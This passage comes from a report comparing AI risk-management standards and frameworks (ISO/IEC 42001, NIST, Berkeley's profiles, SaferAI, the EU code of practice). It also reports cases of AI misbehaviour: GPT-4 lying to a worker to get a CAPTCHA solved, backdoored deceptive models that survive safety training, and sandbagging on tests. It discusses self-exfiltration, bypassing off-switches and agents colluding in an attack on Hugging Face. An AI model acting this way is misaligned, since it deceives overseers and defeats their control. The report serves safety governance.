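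*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that an organisation can comply fully with the framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. This is slightly overstated, because Measure 2.6 does call for the organisation to assess whether its system is safe enough, though only against its own risk tolerance.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates the frameworks of twelve developers and finds that such frameworks "do not fully align with international risk management standards". This is a criticism of the companies, not the standards, and better alignment would not necessarily make the companies safer. A developer could bring its framework closer to ISO 31000 by documenting its criteria more fully without changing its thresholds.

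The report also notes that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not provide one.

### How strong is the evidence?

These assessments all compare or review documents, and none measures whether companies that adopt a standard behave more safely. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, finds little research on whether documenting a system's data, abilities and limitations makes the system safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on the real-world effects of AI risk management limited, partly because few organisations report incidents.

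A proper test would be difficult because catastrophes are too rare to count and there are perhaps a dozen or two frontier developers, several of which hold the same certificate. Researchers would have to study intermediate results, such as how often a risk assessment delays a release or how widely the criteria of certified companies differ. They would need access to developers' records to do this.

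Evidence of this sort is slightly better for company frameworks. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. A written threshold apparently changed what those companies did. Nobody appears to have documented a similar case for ISO/IEC 42001, although certified companies may have made such decisions without announcing them.

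The assessments are also not fully independent of one another, since Ranj Zuhdi co-wrote both the Carnegie article and the Oxford memo. Several assessors have a stake in the proposed remedies. The memo describes the UC Berkeley profile and the framework by Campos and colleagues at SaferAI as "valuable blueprints", and Campos and two other SaferAI staff co-wrote the memo. *Open Problems* has contributors from SaferAI and from the Berkeley centre that produced the profile. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes its own standard.

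These connections matter little for the factual findings, because anyone with a copy of ISO/IEC 42001 can check that it does not mention biological weapons. They matter more for judgements about how serious the gap is and whether a new document would close it. Some of the assessors are also involved in standards work, since staff of the Standards Council of Canada and the AI Standards Hub helped write the memo.

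### Objections from standards bodies and critics

ISO, IEC and NIST do not appear to have published a direct reply to these assessments, but others have defended features that the assessors criticise. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes the ISO/IEC and NIST documents as "foundational but intentionally high-level". They set out what an organisation should govern and monitor, and engineers then have to turn this into technical controls. On this view, it is a mistake to fault ISO/IEC 42001 for lacking a capability threshold, because a management standard is not meant to set technical limits. This defence is reasonable so long as another document sets the threshold and the organisation has to apply it.

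*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that standards bodies work slowly to keep the process inclusive and transparent and to avoid hasty rules that hold back innovation. A threshold that a few companies wrote in a month would be less representative. But *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) treats slowness as a serious limitation of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, given how fast the technology moves. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called the typical development cycle for standards "not fit for purpose for what AI needs" at a meeting reported in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*.

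Pouget and Zuhdi report that members of the European standards committees were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority. Two civil society groups, the consumer organisation ANEC and European Digital Rights, agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. The same argument could apply to thresholds for deaths from an epidemic, but it doesn't support letting the developer choose the threshold instead.

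Another objection is that focusing on catastrophe draws attention away from harms that are already happening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that company frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and to sexual images made without the subject's consent. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds work poorly for risks to fundamental rights, because tests of a model's performance do not reveal those risks. A critic who cares most about these harms could reasonably prefer ISO/IEC 42001 to a framework that deals only with weapons, cyberattacks and runaway AI research, because the standard's broad impact assessment covers unfair treatment as well as danger to life.

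A company can assess the risks of both discrimination and pandemics, but time spent on one leaves staff and auditors less time for the other.

At least one standards body now accepts that frontier models need separate treatment. The American National Standards Institute's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (June 2026) invited companies, academics and civil society to help write a "fit-for-purpose" framework for the most advanced general-purpose systems. The announcement gives advanced cybersecurity and biological threats as examples of the dangers the framework should cover.

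## How does the Berkeley profile fill the gap?

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written a profile that adapts NIST's framework to the most capable AI models. They name dangers that the ISO/IEC standards and NIST's framework leave out, including biological weapons and loss of control. They also advise developers on how to look for these dangers, when to hold a model back and how to prepare to switch it off. They do not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so a developer that follows the profile still chooses its own, though a lax limit is harder to justify.

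### Where the profile came from

In 2021, while planning its framework, NIST mentioned catastrophic risks among the things that make AI hard to manage. In a 2022 paper, revised in February 2023 after the framework came out, Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke judged that NIST had treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. They assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write such guidance, so they drafted some and offered it to NIST and to anyone else working on AI standards.

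The group set conditions for what it would recommend immediately. Guidance had to be clear, affordable, likely to stay usable for ten years, and compatible with companies' existing risk procedures and with documents from NIST, ISO and the EU. Someone also had to be able to check whether a developer had followed it, even if nobody could yet measure the risk itself. Topics that needed more work, including a profile for general-purpose AI, went on a list for later. These conditions probably help explain why the group's advice contains almost no fixed limits, since limits would have been much harder to fit to everyone's existing documents.

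The 2022 paper also included a scale for rating how bad an outcome would be. Barrett and colleagues took it from an older NIST publication on risk assessment and added factors that could lead to a catastrophe for society. They generally used "risk" to mean possible harm, whereas ISO 31000 defines it as any deviation from an organisation's objectives.

The Berkeley group also wrote the profile. Version 1.0 appeared in 2023, and Version 1.1 followed in January 2025. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes Version 1.1 as the first annual update.

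### How it works

Version 1.1 of *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) keeps NIST's subcategories and prints its own advice beside them, so a developer that already uses NIST's framework can adopt the advice without reorganising its procedures. Below this advice, it reprints the suggestions from NIST's Playbook and Generative AI Profile that Barrett, Newman and colleagues consider most useful for large models. They say so where they have nothing to add, as for Map 1.4 on business value. A companion document maps the advice to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 and the EU's AI Act.

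A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could make the profile's steps subject to audit by writing them into its management system, though using the profile does not by itself involve an auditor.

The profile is intended for organisations of any size that develop large, state-of-the-art models. Barrett and colleagues include research projects and models that a developer never plans to offer to outsiders, because anyone with access could still misuse them. This scope is broader than that of several of the companies' ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which mostly cover products on sale.

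The profile sets a minimum of nine steps. Most of them concern finding dangers, setting limits and deciding whether to proceed. The others are to track important risks that nobody can measure yet, to apply controls that reduce risk throughout a model's life, to report risks to regulators, customers and affected communities, and to take responsibility for any task that the developer is better placed to do than the companies using its model. That last step helps when the pharmaceutical company retrains a model from Larkspur, the fictional developer, and weakens its refusals. Larkspur made the model and can test how easily retraining removes its safeguards, so under the profile it should not leave that testing to the customer.

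### Finding the dangers

Under NIST's Map 1.1, a developer documents a system's intended purposes and possible effects. Barrett and colleagues tell the developer to also identify uses, misuses and abuses it could reasonably foresee, such as disinformation and help with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They suggest involving security, legal and marketing staff as well as engineers, and perhaps social scientists and historians, who may notice dangers that arise from how a model interacts with the rest of society. To complete this step, Larkspur would have to consider more than customer satisfaction and billing errors.

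Map 5.1 covers the likelihood and size of each effect. Under it, Barrett and colleagues list about a dozen factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm. One is that the same fault might appear in hospitals, banks and power grids at once because they all rely on the same model. Others are large-scale manipulation of the public, misuse for weapons, and disruption of the labour market.

Several more concern loss of control. A model might deceive people, improve its own algorithms, or pursue goals its designers did not intend. It might have "situational awareness", which includes the ability to distinguish testing from real use. Elsewhere in the profile, Barrett and colleagues name "loss of understanding and control" and give the example of a system that escapes a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and copies itself to another computer. The annexes of ISO/IEC 42001 contain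 nothing comparable.

The Berkeley profile supports the list with experiments. In one test, an early version of GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by pretending to have a vision impairment. The testers had given the model the goals of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, but had not specifically told it to lie. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers deliberately made models deceptive and then could not remove the behaviour with standard safety training. These experiments show that a developer cannot assume that its model is honest during a test, or that it could train deception away if it found any, though neither shows that a model would escape its operators.

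Barrett and colleagues also want developers to weigh the size of a harm, not only its likelihood, especially where the harm would be irreversible. They suggest that developers first rate a harm in words, then estimate the possible deaths or years of healthy life lost, to reveal which scenarios are orders of magnitude worse than others. Estimating deaths would expose the flaw in Larkspur's scoring table, which treats an epidemic as less than twice as bad as a persistent billing error.

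The profile has no formula for combining the factors. Barrett and colleagues expect greater harm where more factors are present, and say a later version may include a scoring system.

For Measure 1.1, they recommend red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The testers should look for help with weapons, skill at cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, manipulation and deception, as well as bias. Some of the practical advice is quite specific:

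- Experts in the subject and in language models should together spend substantial time probing the model. Barrett and colleagues quote Anthropic's figure of more than 100 hours.
- Testers should examine an early version, before the developer has trained it to behave well, and then test the final version again.
- If the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), testers should check whether further training would strip out its safeguards.
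- Independent testers should take part where appropriate, with enough time and access. A shallow test may do harm by giving false assurance.

Under the Berkeley profile, a developer must not drop a risk because it is hard to measure. NIST's framework has a similar idea in Measure 3.2, where organisations "consider" ways of tracking such risks, but Barrett and colleagues make it part of the minimum. They also concede that testers may find it difficult or even impossible to detect some dangerous abilities of increasingly advanced models, so a clean test result offers only limited reassurance.

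### Map 1.5, line by line

Map 1.5 is the most important step for the question of limits. NIST's subcategory is one sentence long, but the framework's opening chapter and the optional Playbook contain related advice. The table shows all of it alongside the Berkeley additions.

| What NIST asks for | What Berkeley adds | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Determine and document risk tolerances (Map 1.5 itself) | Set thresholds that prevent risks with a substantial probability of significant, severe or catastrophic outcomes, if safeguards are inadequate | What probability is "substantial", and which safeguards are adequate |
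| State the criteria and assumptions behind the tolerances (Playbook) | Consider widely recognised notions of unacceptable risk to users, communities, society and the planet, as well as the company's own tolerance | Whose notions count, and what to do if they conflict |
| Identify the maximum risk above which a system will not enter or stay in use (Playbook) | Express thresholds in numbers, in words or both | The maximum |
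| Stop safely when catastrophic risks are present (opening chapter) | Apply this instruction when setting thresholds, with an example about AI agents | When a risk is "present" |
| Nothing comparable | Consider a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold | Whether to have a margin, and how wide |
| Review uses outside the intended purpose (Playbook) | Decide which categories of use to forbid, based partly on possible high-stakes misuse | Which uses to forbid |

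The second row partly corrects NIST's definition of risk tolerance as the organisation's own readiness to bear risk. To defend its threshold, Larkspur would have to consider what the people at risk would accept, not just whether the company would survive a disaster. However, it would not have to ask those people or get anyone outside the company to agree with its answer.

The example about agents in the fourth row comes closest to an actual limit. A company could decide never to develop or deploy agents that can cause physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced manipulation, if there is a substantial chance that they will not follow human intentions and nobody can adequately prevent or detect this. This rule addresses loss of control without requiring an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, but the company must still judge what chance of disobedience is "substantial".

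Under this version of Map 1.5, the cautious director would have a stronger case in the debate over Larkspur's launch. The trial showed that the model helps novices plan the production of a pathogen, an outcome named in the profile, and the director could argue that a filter nobody has tested against determined attackers is not an adequate safeguard. The sales director could reply that very few people want to start an epidemic, so the probability is not "substantial". Barrett and colleagues do not settle this argument, but they make it harder to avoid, and Larkspur would need to record which side won and why.

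Barrett and colleagues also quote a slightly different version of NIST's instruction, from the Generative AI Profile. Its unacceptable risks include cases where "large-scale risks could occur", whereas the original refers to catastrophic risks that "are present". Almost any frontier model could contribute to some large-scale harm, so the later wording, read strictly, would require stopping nearly all development. Most developers will presumably read it less strictly, but they cannot tell from the wording how much less strict to be.

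### Going ahead, holding back and switching off

NIST's Manage 1.1 requires a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. Barrett and colleagues make that decision depend on the other minimum steps, which a developer should check or update before each major stage or investment. NIST's instruction to stop is easy to miss in the framework itself, and they repeat it where a team has to decide.

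A company that waits until a model is finished to decide whether to proceed has already spent the money and has a strong incentive to say yes. Under Manage 1.3, Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the computation for training frontier models in steps, for example by no more than three times at once, and testing after each step. A developer that wanted 20 times the computation of its last model would pause to test at three times and at nine times. The threefold figure, one of very few numbers in the profile, limits how much a developer can scale up between tests but does not restrict what it may build after testing.

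Manage 2.4 covers switching off systems that misbehave. For frontier models, Barrett and colleagues suggest preparing an emergency shutdown, with a direct line to the data centre so that its operators can cut off the hardware at once. They warn in a footnote that advanced systems may need special design to stop them bypassing an off-switch. NIST and the ISO/IEC standards assume the switch will work, so even a footnote is progress, though it cites research and gives no method.

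The advice on release is firmer. A developer should release a model gradually, or keep it on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. This would have helped Larkspur when outsiders got past its filter a month after launch. If Larkspur had published the weights, it could not have recalled them. Barrett and colleagues therefore say that a developer should not publish a frontier model's weights until it has enough confidence in its safeguards and a more restricted release has gone without substantial harm for a "sufficient" time, whose length they do not specify. They expect such confidence to be particularly hard to reach for the most capable models.

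### Testing the profile on released models

The group tested version 1.0 on four models that were already public: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated how well each developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" if they found too little information (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023, *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*). They gave reasons for every rating in an appendix. For version 1.1, they repeated the exercise on newer models in a separate document.

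They acknowledge two limits of the test. They used only public information, and they applied the profile afterwards as outsiders, although it is meant to guide developers while they build a model. The ratings therefore depend on what a company published as well as on what it did. A developer that tested its model thoroughly but kept the results secret could be rated "unclear". Version 1.1 has the same problem. In it, Barrett and colleagues note that xAI released Grok-1 in stages before publishing the weights, but that they do not know what safety testing xAI did.

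The exercise shows that an outsider can compare companies on each step, which nobody could do with two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It cannot establish whether a developer with high ratings makes safer models.

### Recommendations on intolerable risk

A month after version 1.1, five of its eight authors published *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a longer treatment of thresholds. The immediate reason was a promise 16 technology companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the point at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The paper advises companies and governments on where that point should be.

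The definition of intolerable risk covers severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy and social values. A first draft in November 2024 covered only malicious use of a model's capabilities. A later version, written after workshops with people from industry, government and civil society, added large-scale discrimination and other harms that build up slowly. The wider scope addresses the worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. But it also makes a common limit harder to set, because there is no obvious way to compare a rise in inequality with an epidemic.

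For weapons, they recommend setting the threshold where a model helps someone plan or carry out an attack substantially more than sources such as internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals do. For cyber operations, one threshold is the ability to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. They would set these thresholds well before disaster. Self-replication, for example, might be a red line, but the threshold should lie several levels below it. They would also rather accept "good, not perfect" thresholds than wait for better data. For models whose weights the developer will publish, they suggest setting a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert.

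Raman and colleagues also address how to read an uncertain result. Suppose Larkspur's threshold is a rise of 30 percentage points in novices' success at a difficult task. Its trial finds a rise of 25 points, but it has so few volunteers that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 38. (These numbers are invented.) The model passes if Larkspur looks only at the average, but fails if it looks at the top of the range. Raman and colleagues describe both methods, but they advise running a larger trial when the range overlaps the threshold. Under this advice, Larkspur could not benefit from running a small, imprecise study.

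Two other recommendations would change Larkspur's position more. The first is that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users can get around virtually all of them or remove them by further training. For those thresholds, Larkspur would have to judge its model by what it can do without its filter. This view of safeguards was reasonable in early 2025, but it could become too pessimistic if safeguards improve. A developer might also object that ignoring safeguards reduces the incentive to improve them.

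On marginal risk, Raman and colleagues accept comparisons with what people can do using the internet, but call it a "slippery slope" to judge each new model only against those already available. They are strictest about published weights, which a developer cannot recall. Their position is consistent with the case for a fixed baseline, though they do not propose a particular year or a total for the whole industry.

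Raman and colleagues state that they "do not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes". They call the level that matters "substantial", which they define only as greater than detectable. Some of their sample thresholds have placeholders instead of figures. One describes AI systems that do research on their own, speeding up the development of machine learning by "y%" and making loss of control "z%" more likely. Crossing a threshold would not always stop a project, since in some cases it might only call for stronger risk management.

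The blanks are partly deliberate. Raman and colleagues argue that industry should not set risk tolerances alone, because societies differ in how much risk they can bear and companies have different priorities from the public. They cite a survey in which 51–78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. In their scheme, regulators would decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers would have to show that their models stay below that level. The position is consistent, but developers set the acceptable level themselves until a regulator does.

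### A profile for AI agents

In version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues warned of the risks of AI agents but put off most of the practical guidance because they considered the technology too new. They did recommend that developers keep agents with hazardous capabilities in sandboxes and limit their access to the internet. That advice was relevant to the July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But much of version 1.1 concerns the abilities of a single model, and hundreds of agents acted together in that evaluation.

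The group published a separate Agentic AI profile in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), its six authors hold that model-centred approaches cannot adequately handle systems that make decisions on their own. Bay Area Science's launch event notice, *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, adds that agents share many risks with other advanced AI but need their own governance because they can operate independently.

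The new profile centres on loss of control, covering agents that undermine human oversight, copy themselves or collude with one another. An early critique, Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), calls it the most comprehensive public framework on the subject but considers it better at identifying risks than at specifying controls. The critic is promoting a rival catalogue of controls, but the complaint is similar to a limitation acknowledged in version 1.1, which listed a comprehensive set of controls among the things still to come.

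### Is it too long, too costly or too soft?

Version 1.1 runs to more than 80 pages before the references, much of it in dense tables that mix Berkeley's advice with excerpts from two NIST documents. The nine minimum steps and a separate quick guide make it more manageable. Frontier developers surely have the staff to read it all. The length is a bigger problem for outsiders, because a company can claim to follow the profile without specifying which of its several hundred suggestions it follows.

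Barrett and colleagues accept that following the profile would impose some costs on developers of the largest models. They expect minimal costs for companies that build applications on those models, and no substantial effect on developers of small, narrow systems. A hundred hours of expert time costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Delay is probably a bigger problem, because testing after every threefold increase in computation and releasing a model in stages could both give a less careful rival time to get ahead. Barrett and colleagues hope that if everyone adopts such practices, companies will be able to compete without giving up safety, but a company whose rivals don't adopt them could still fall behind.

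The objection that the profile is too soft is stronger. Even under the minimum steps, developers should apply controls "as appropriate", a phrase that also leaves much open in ISO/IEC 42001. The thresholds depend on words such as "substantial" and "sufficient". A defender could reply that setting a numerical threshold too early would be worse than having none, and Barrett and colleagues do describe best practice in this field as young. But the profile still leaves room for a company that wants to do as little as possible.

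Barrett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They do not cover everything a hospital or a bank would need, or how a developer should secure its ordinary computer networks. Their list of unfinished topics is more troubling here, because it includes three that matter for loss of control: how to measure whether a system's goals match its designers' intentions, how to measure situational awareness, and how to detect a model that tampers with measurements to make its results look good. The profile identifies the danger of losing control much more clearly than the general standards do, but it does not yet explain how to measure some of that danger's most important parts.

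Researchers have taken notice of the Agentic AI profile. For example, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, an August 2026 paper that extends another risk framework to AI agents, cites it. However, a citation does not show that developers use the profile. Neither does a resemblance between the profile and a company's behaviour, because Barrett and colleagues based part of their guidance on things that OpenAI, DeepMind and Hugging Face were already doing. Better evidence would be a developer that committed itself to the nine steps and published what it had done on each.

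Voluntary guidance can have some force without formal adoption. In their 2022 paper, Barrett and colleagues suggested that courts and insurers might expect developers to follow NIST's framework as part of taking due care. A lawyer suing Larkspur after a disaster could likewise ask why it had ignored detailed public advice on the danger its own trial had revealed. That prospect might make Larkspur's board more careful, but a lawsuit over an epidemic would come only after people had died.

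In December 2023, just after a leadership crisis at OpenAI, Barrett and colleagues argued that voluntary use is not enough, because promises that depend on executives' support are fragile. They called for further standards with criteria for unacceptable risk, laws that make such standards mandatory for developers of these models, and regulators with the authority and money to enforce them. It matters that the new standards come first, because a regulator that made version 1.1 compulsory as it stands would have to decide what "substantial" and "sufficient" mean or accept each developer's own reading.

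## What do other proposals add to the standards?

Like the Berkeley profile, the other main proposals name the most serious dangers and expect developers to decide in advance how much risk is too much. SaferAI has worked out how to connect a risk limit to specific tests and safeguards. The European Union's code of practice is backed by a regulator that can order a model off the market. Industry and Chinese researchers have contributed lists of dangers and ideas about thresholds. In nearly all of these proposals, though, the developer chooses the limit.

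### SaferAI's framework

Campos and colleagues start with the choice that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves most open, which is how much risk to accept. Their framework has four main steps:

1. Set the tolerance. Regulators should do this in principle. Until they do, the developer sets and documents its own after consulting the public, and justifies any large departure from the norms of other industries.
2. Model the paths to harm. The developer starts from risks in published research and may drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Testers also explore the model without a fixed list, to find dangers nobody predicted. The developer then builds a risk model for each danger, with an estimate of how likely each step is.
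3. Turn the tolerance into pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually through the model's score on a test, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level.
4. Assign roles, so that somebody owns each risk and somebody else can challenge the owner's decisions.

### One pair from start to finish

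Campos and colleagues illustrate the third step with a fictional pairing of a test score and a security requirement. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must protect it at security level 3, on a scale that rates how hard a model is to steal. The pairing is based on a risk tolerance whose wording is ambiguous, but which presumably allows a chance of less than 1% a year that the model causes at least $500 million in economic damage.

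Suppose that Larkspur, the fictional developer, adopts this pair. (The remaining numbers are invented.) In Larkspur's risk model, criminals steal an AI model and then use it to attack large companies. Experts estimate that a gang that stole a model scoring 60% would have a 20% chance of causing $500 million in damage within a year. With its current security, the chance of theft is 10% a year. The risk is therefore 10% × 20%, or 2%, which is twice the tolerance. Level 3 security would cut the chance of theft to 2% and the risk to 0.4%, so Larkspur requires level 3 for any model that scores 60%.

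Larkspur does all this before the final training run. It forecasts from the performance of earlier models that the next one will pass 60%, and it starts improving its security at once. Campos and colleagues recommend this timing because strong security takes a long time to build and managers face less commercial pressure when no release is near.

Larkspur tests the model repeatedly during training. When the score passes 60%, outside auditors check whether the company has reached level 3. If it has not, Larkspur pauses development until it has.

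The next year's model scores 80%, and the experts now put the gang's chance of success at 60%. Even with level 3 security, the risk is 2% × 60%, or 1.2%, so Larkspur needs better security before it can continue. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and safeguards) determine the third.

This pair covers only theft. A paying customer could misuse the model without stealing it, so Larkspur needs another pair for that risk. Its control indicator might be how many times a month users get past the model's refusals. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that the developer divides among dangers. On the first set of figures, theft uses 0.4 percentage points of the 1% tolerance, which leaves 0.6 for misuse by customers.

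Loss of control needs a different kind of safeguard because once a model can cause a catastrophe by itself, a developer can no longer argue that it lacks the ability. The developer instead needs positive evidence that the model will not cause one. Campos and colleagues call methods for producing this evidence "assurance processes". One possible indicator is the share of a model's internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer accurately. But when they wrote in early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for a large language model. The framework therefore sets out what a developer would have to prove about such a model without providing a way to prove it.

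Making the estimates is also harder than doing the arithmetic. Campos and colleagues concede that existing methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk below a tolerance. Larkspur's experts might reasonably have estimated the gang's chance of success at 5% or at 50%, and at 50%, level 3 security would only just have met the limit.

The governance roles in SaferAI's framework require no new science. A senior manager owns each risk and makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges that manager but owns no risks. The board oversees both, and auditors test whether the system works. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Larkspur's head of product could decide alone to accept the residual risk of an epidemic. Under SaferAI's framework, the head of product might still own that risk, but a chief risk officer who isn't responsible for launching products would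 challenge the decision.

### How developers' own frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) then used the framework to score 12 companies' published safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria are split into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each group, criteria the researchers considered more important carry more weight. Firm commitments score higher than tentative ones, such as those worded with "may".

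Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A hypothetical company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. No company scored higher than Meta's 22%, and none stated a tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. xAI and OpenAI describe severe harms but don't state what probability of them they would accept. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Stelling and colleagues also found almost no evidence that companies had sought outside guidance on their tolerances.

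Safeguards against loss of control did worse still, with a median of 6%. The companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

These scores show how little an outsider can predict from the documents. Someone who read all 12 would not learn how likely a disaster would have to be for any of the companies to cancel a release. But Stelling and colleagues measured only what the frameworks contain, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not measure how safe the company is. Companies may do more or less than they publish. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its properties, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. A framework also earns points for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model.

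A comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates the first limitation. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit. Yet OpenAI reports having an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and that standard requires internal audits. The zero therefore means that OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risk gives internal auditors no role, not that the company has none. This is a narrower criticism, but still a useful one.

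The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. SaferAI staff derived the criteria from SaferAI's own framework and describe them as an aspiration, so a low score partly measures distance from one organisation's ideal. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Other raters weigh other evidence and get different results. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, whereas the rating site AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

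The gap between typical and best practice may be the most useful result for anyone writing a standard. In governance, the median score was 20%, but a company that copied its best peers would have scored 75%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the figures were 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but most companies have not adopted them, while good methods of analysing these risks may not exist yet. A standard could therefore help with governance immediately, but it could not supply risk estimates that nobody knows how to make.

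Some of the scores are already out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it published its reasons at length. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's policy set one threshold at roughly doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The next version refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates, which is much harder to test.

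### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for certain large-scale harms that these models could cause. A code of practice published on 10 July 2025 describes in detail one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show this by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

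The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the duties on systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so they could be far more specific than a committee writing for every organisation that uses AI.

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine:

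- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, including cases where a model makes them easier for people with little expertise.
- Loss of control, defined as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

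The chapter covers loss of control in much more detail than the general standards do. Signatories must try to prevent a model from deceiving them during tests, which it could do, for instance, by deliberately underperforming. The chapter counts the model among possible "insider threats", since it might copy its own weights out of the company. Its list of dangerous tendencies includes collusion with other AI systems, which became an obvious concern after hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

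Besides the four named risks, a signatory must look for others that threaten public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The chapter combines a fixed list with a procedure for finding risks outside it, an approach that Ziosi and colleagues later recommended for future standards.

#### Risk tiers

For each of the four named risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or safeguards fail. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, assess the model again and, if necessary, withhold the model or withdraw it from the market.

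Larkspur's scoring table would not be enough under these rules. The chapter allows risk estimates in words or in a table of likelihood and impact, but Larkspur would also have to define a capability tier for biological weapons, such as a 30-point rise in novices' success at a difficult laboratory task, and describe in advance the safeguards it would need at that tier.

Google signed the code, so it faces a similar change. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind called its capability levels for misaligned models "exploratory" and set no acceptance criteria for them. The code requires measurable tiers for loss of control, as it does for the other named risks.

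The developer still decides where the tiers lie. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers decide what risk is acceptable, but argues that defining the criteria beforehand stops them from adjusting their tolerance when a release is near. This is slightly too strong, because a signatory may update its framework, though it must record how and why and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. Larkspur could still replace a strict rule with a lax one after a worrying trial, but it would have to tell the regulator.

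#### Who checks

Outsiders check a signatory's work in two ways. First, independent evaluators must test the model for systemic risks before release. They must not depend on the signatory financially or managerially, and the chapter suggests that most tests need at least 20 business days. A signatory may skip this step if its model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

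Second, the developer reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer normally submits a report by the time a model goes on sale. The report justifies the decision to release the model, gives the test results and identifies the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, the developer generally updates the report at least every six months.

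The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can demand information, get access to a model for testing, require safeguards, order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers when discussions are not enough. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and that employees can report violations through a secure channel. The drafters of the safety chapter had asked for such a channel a year earlier.

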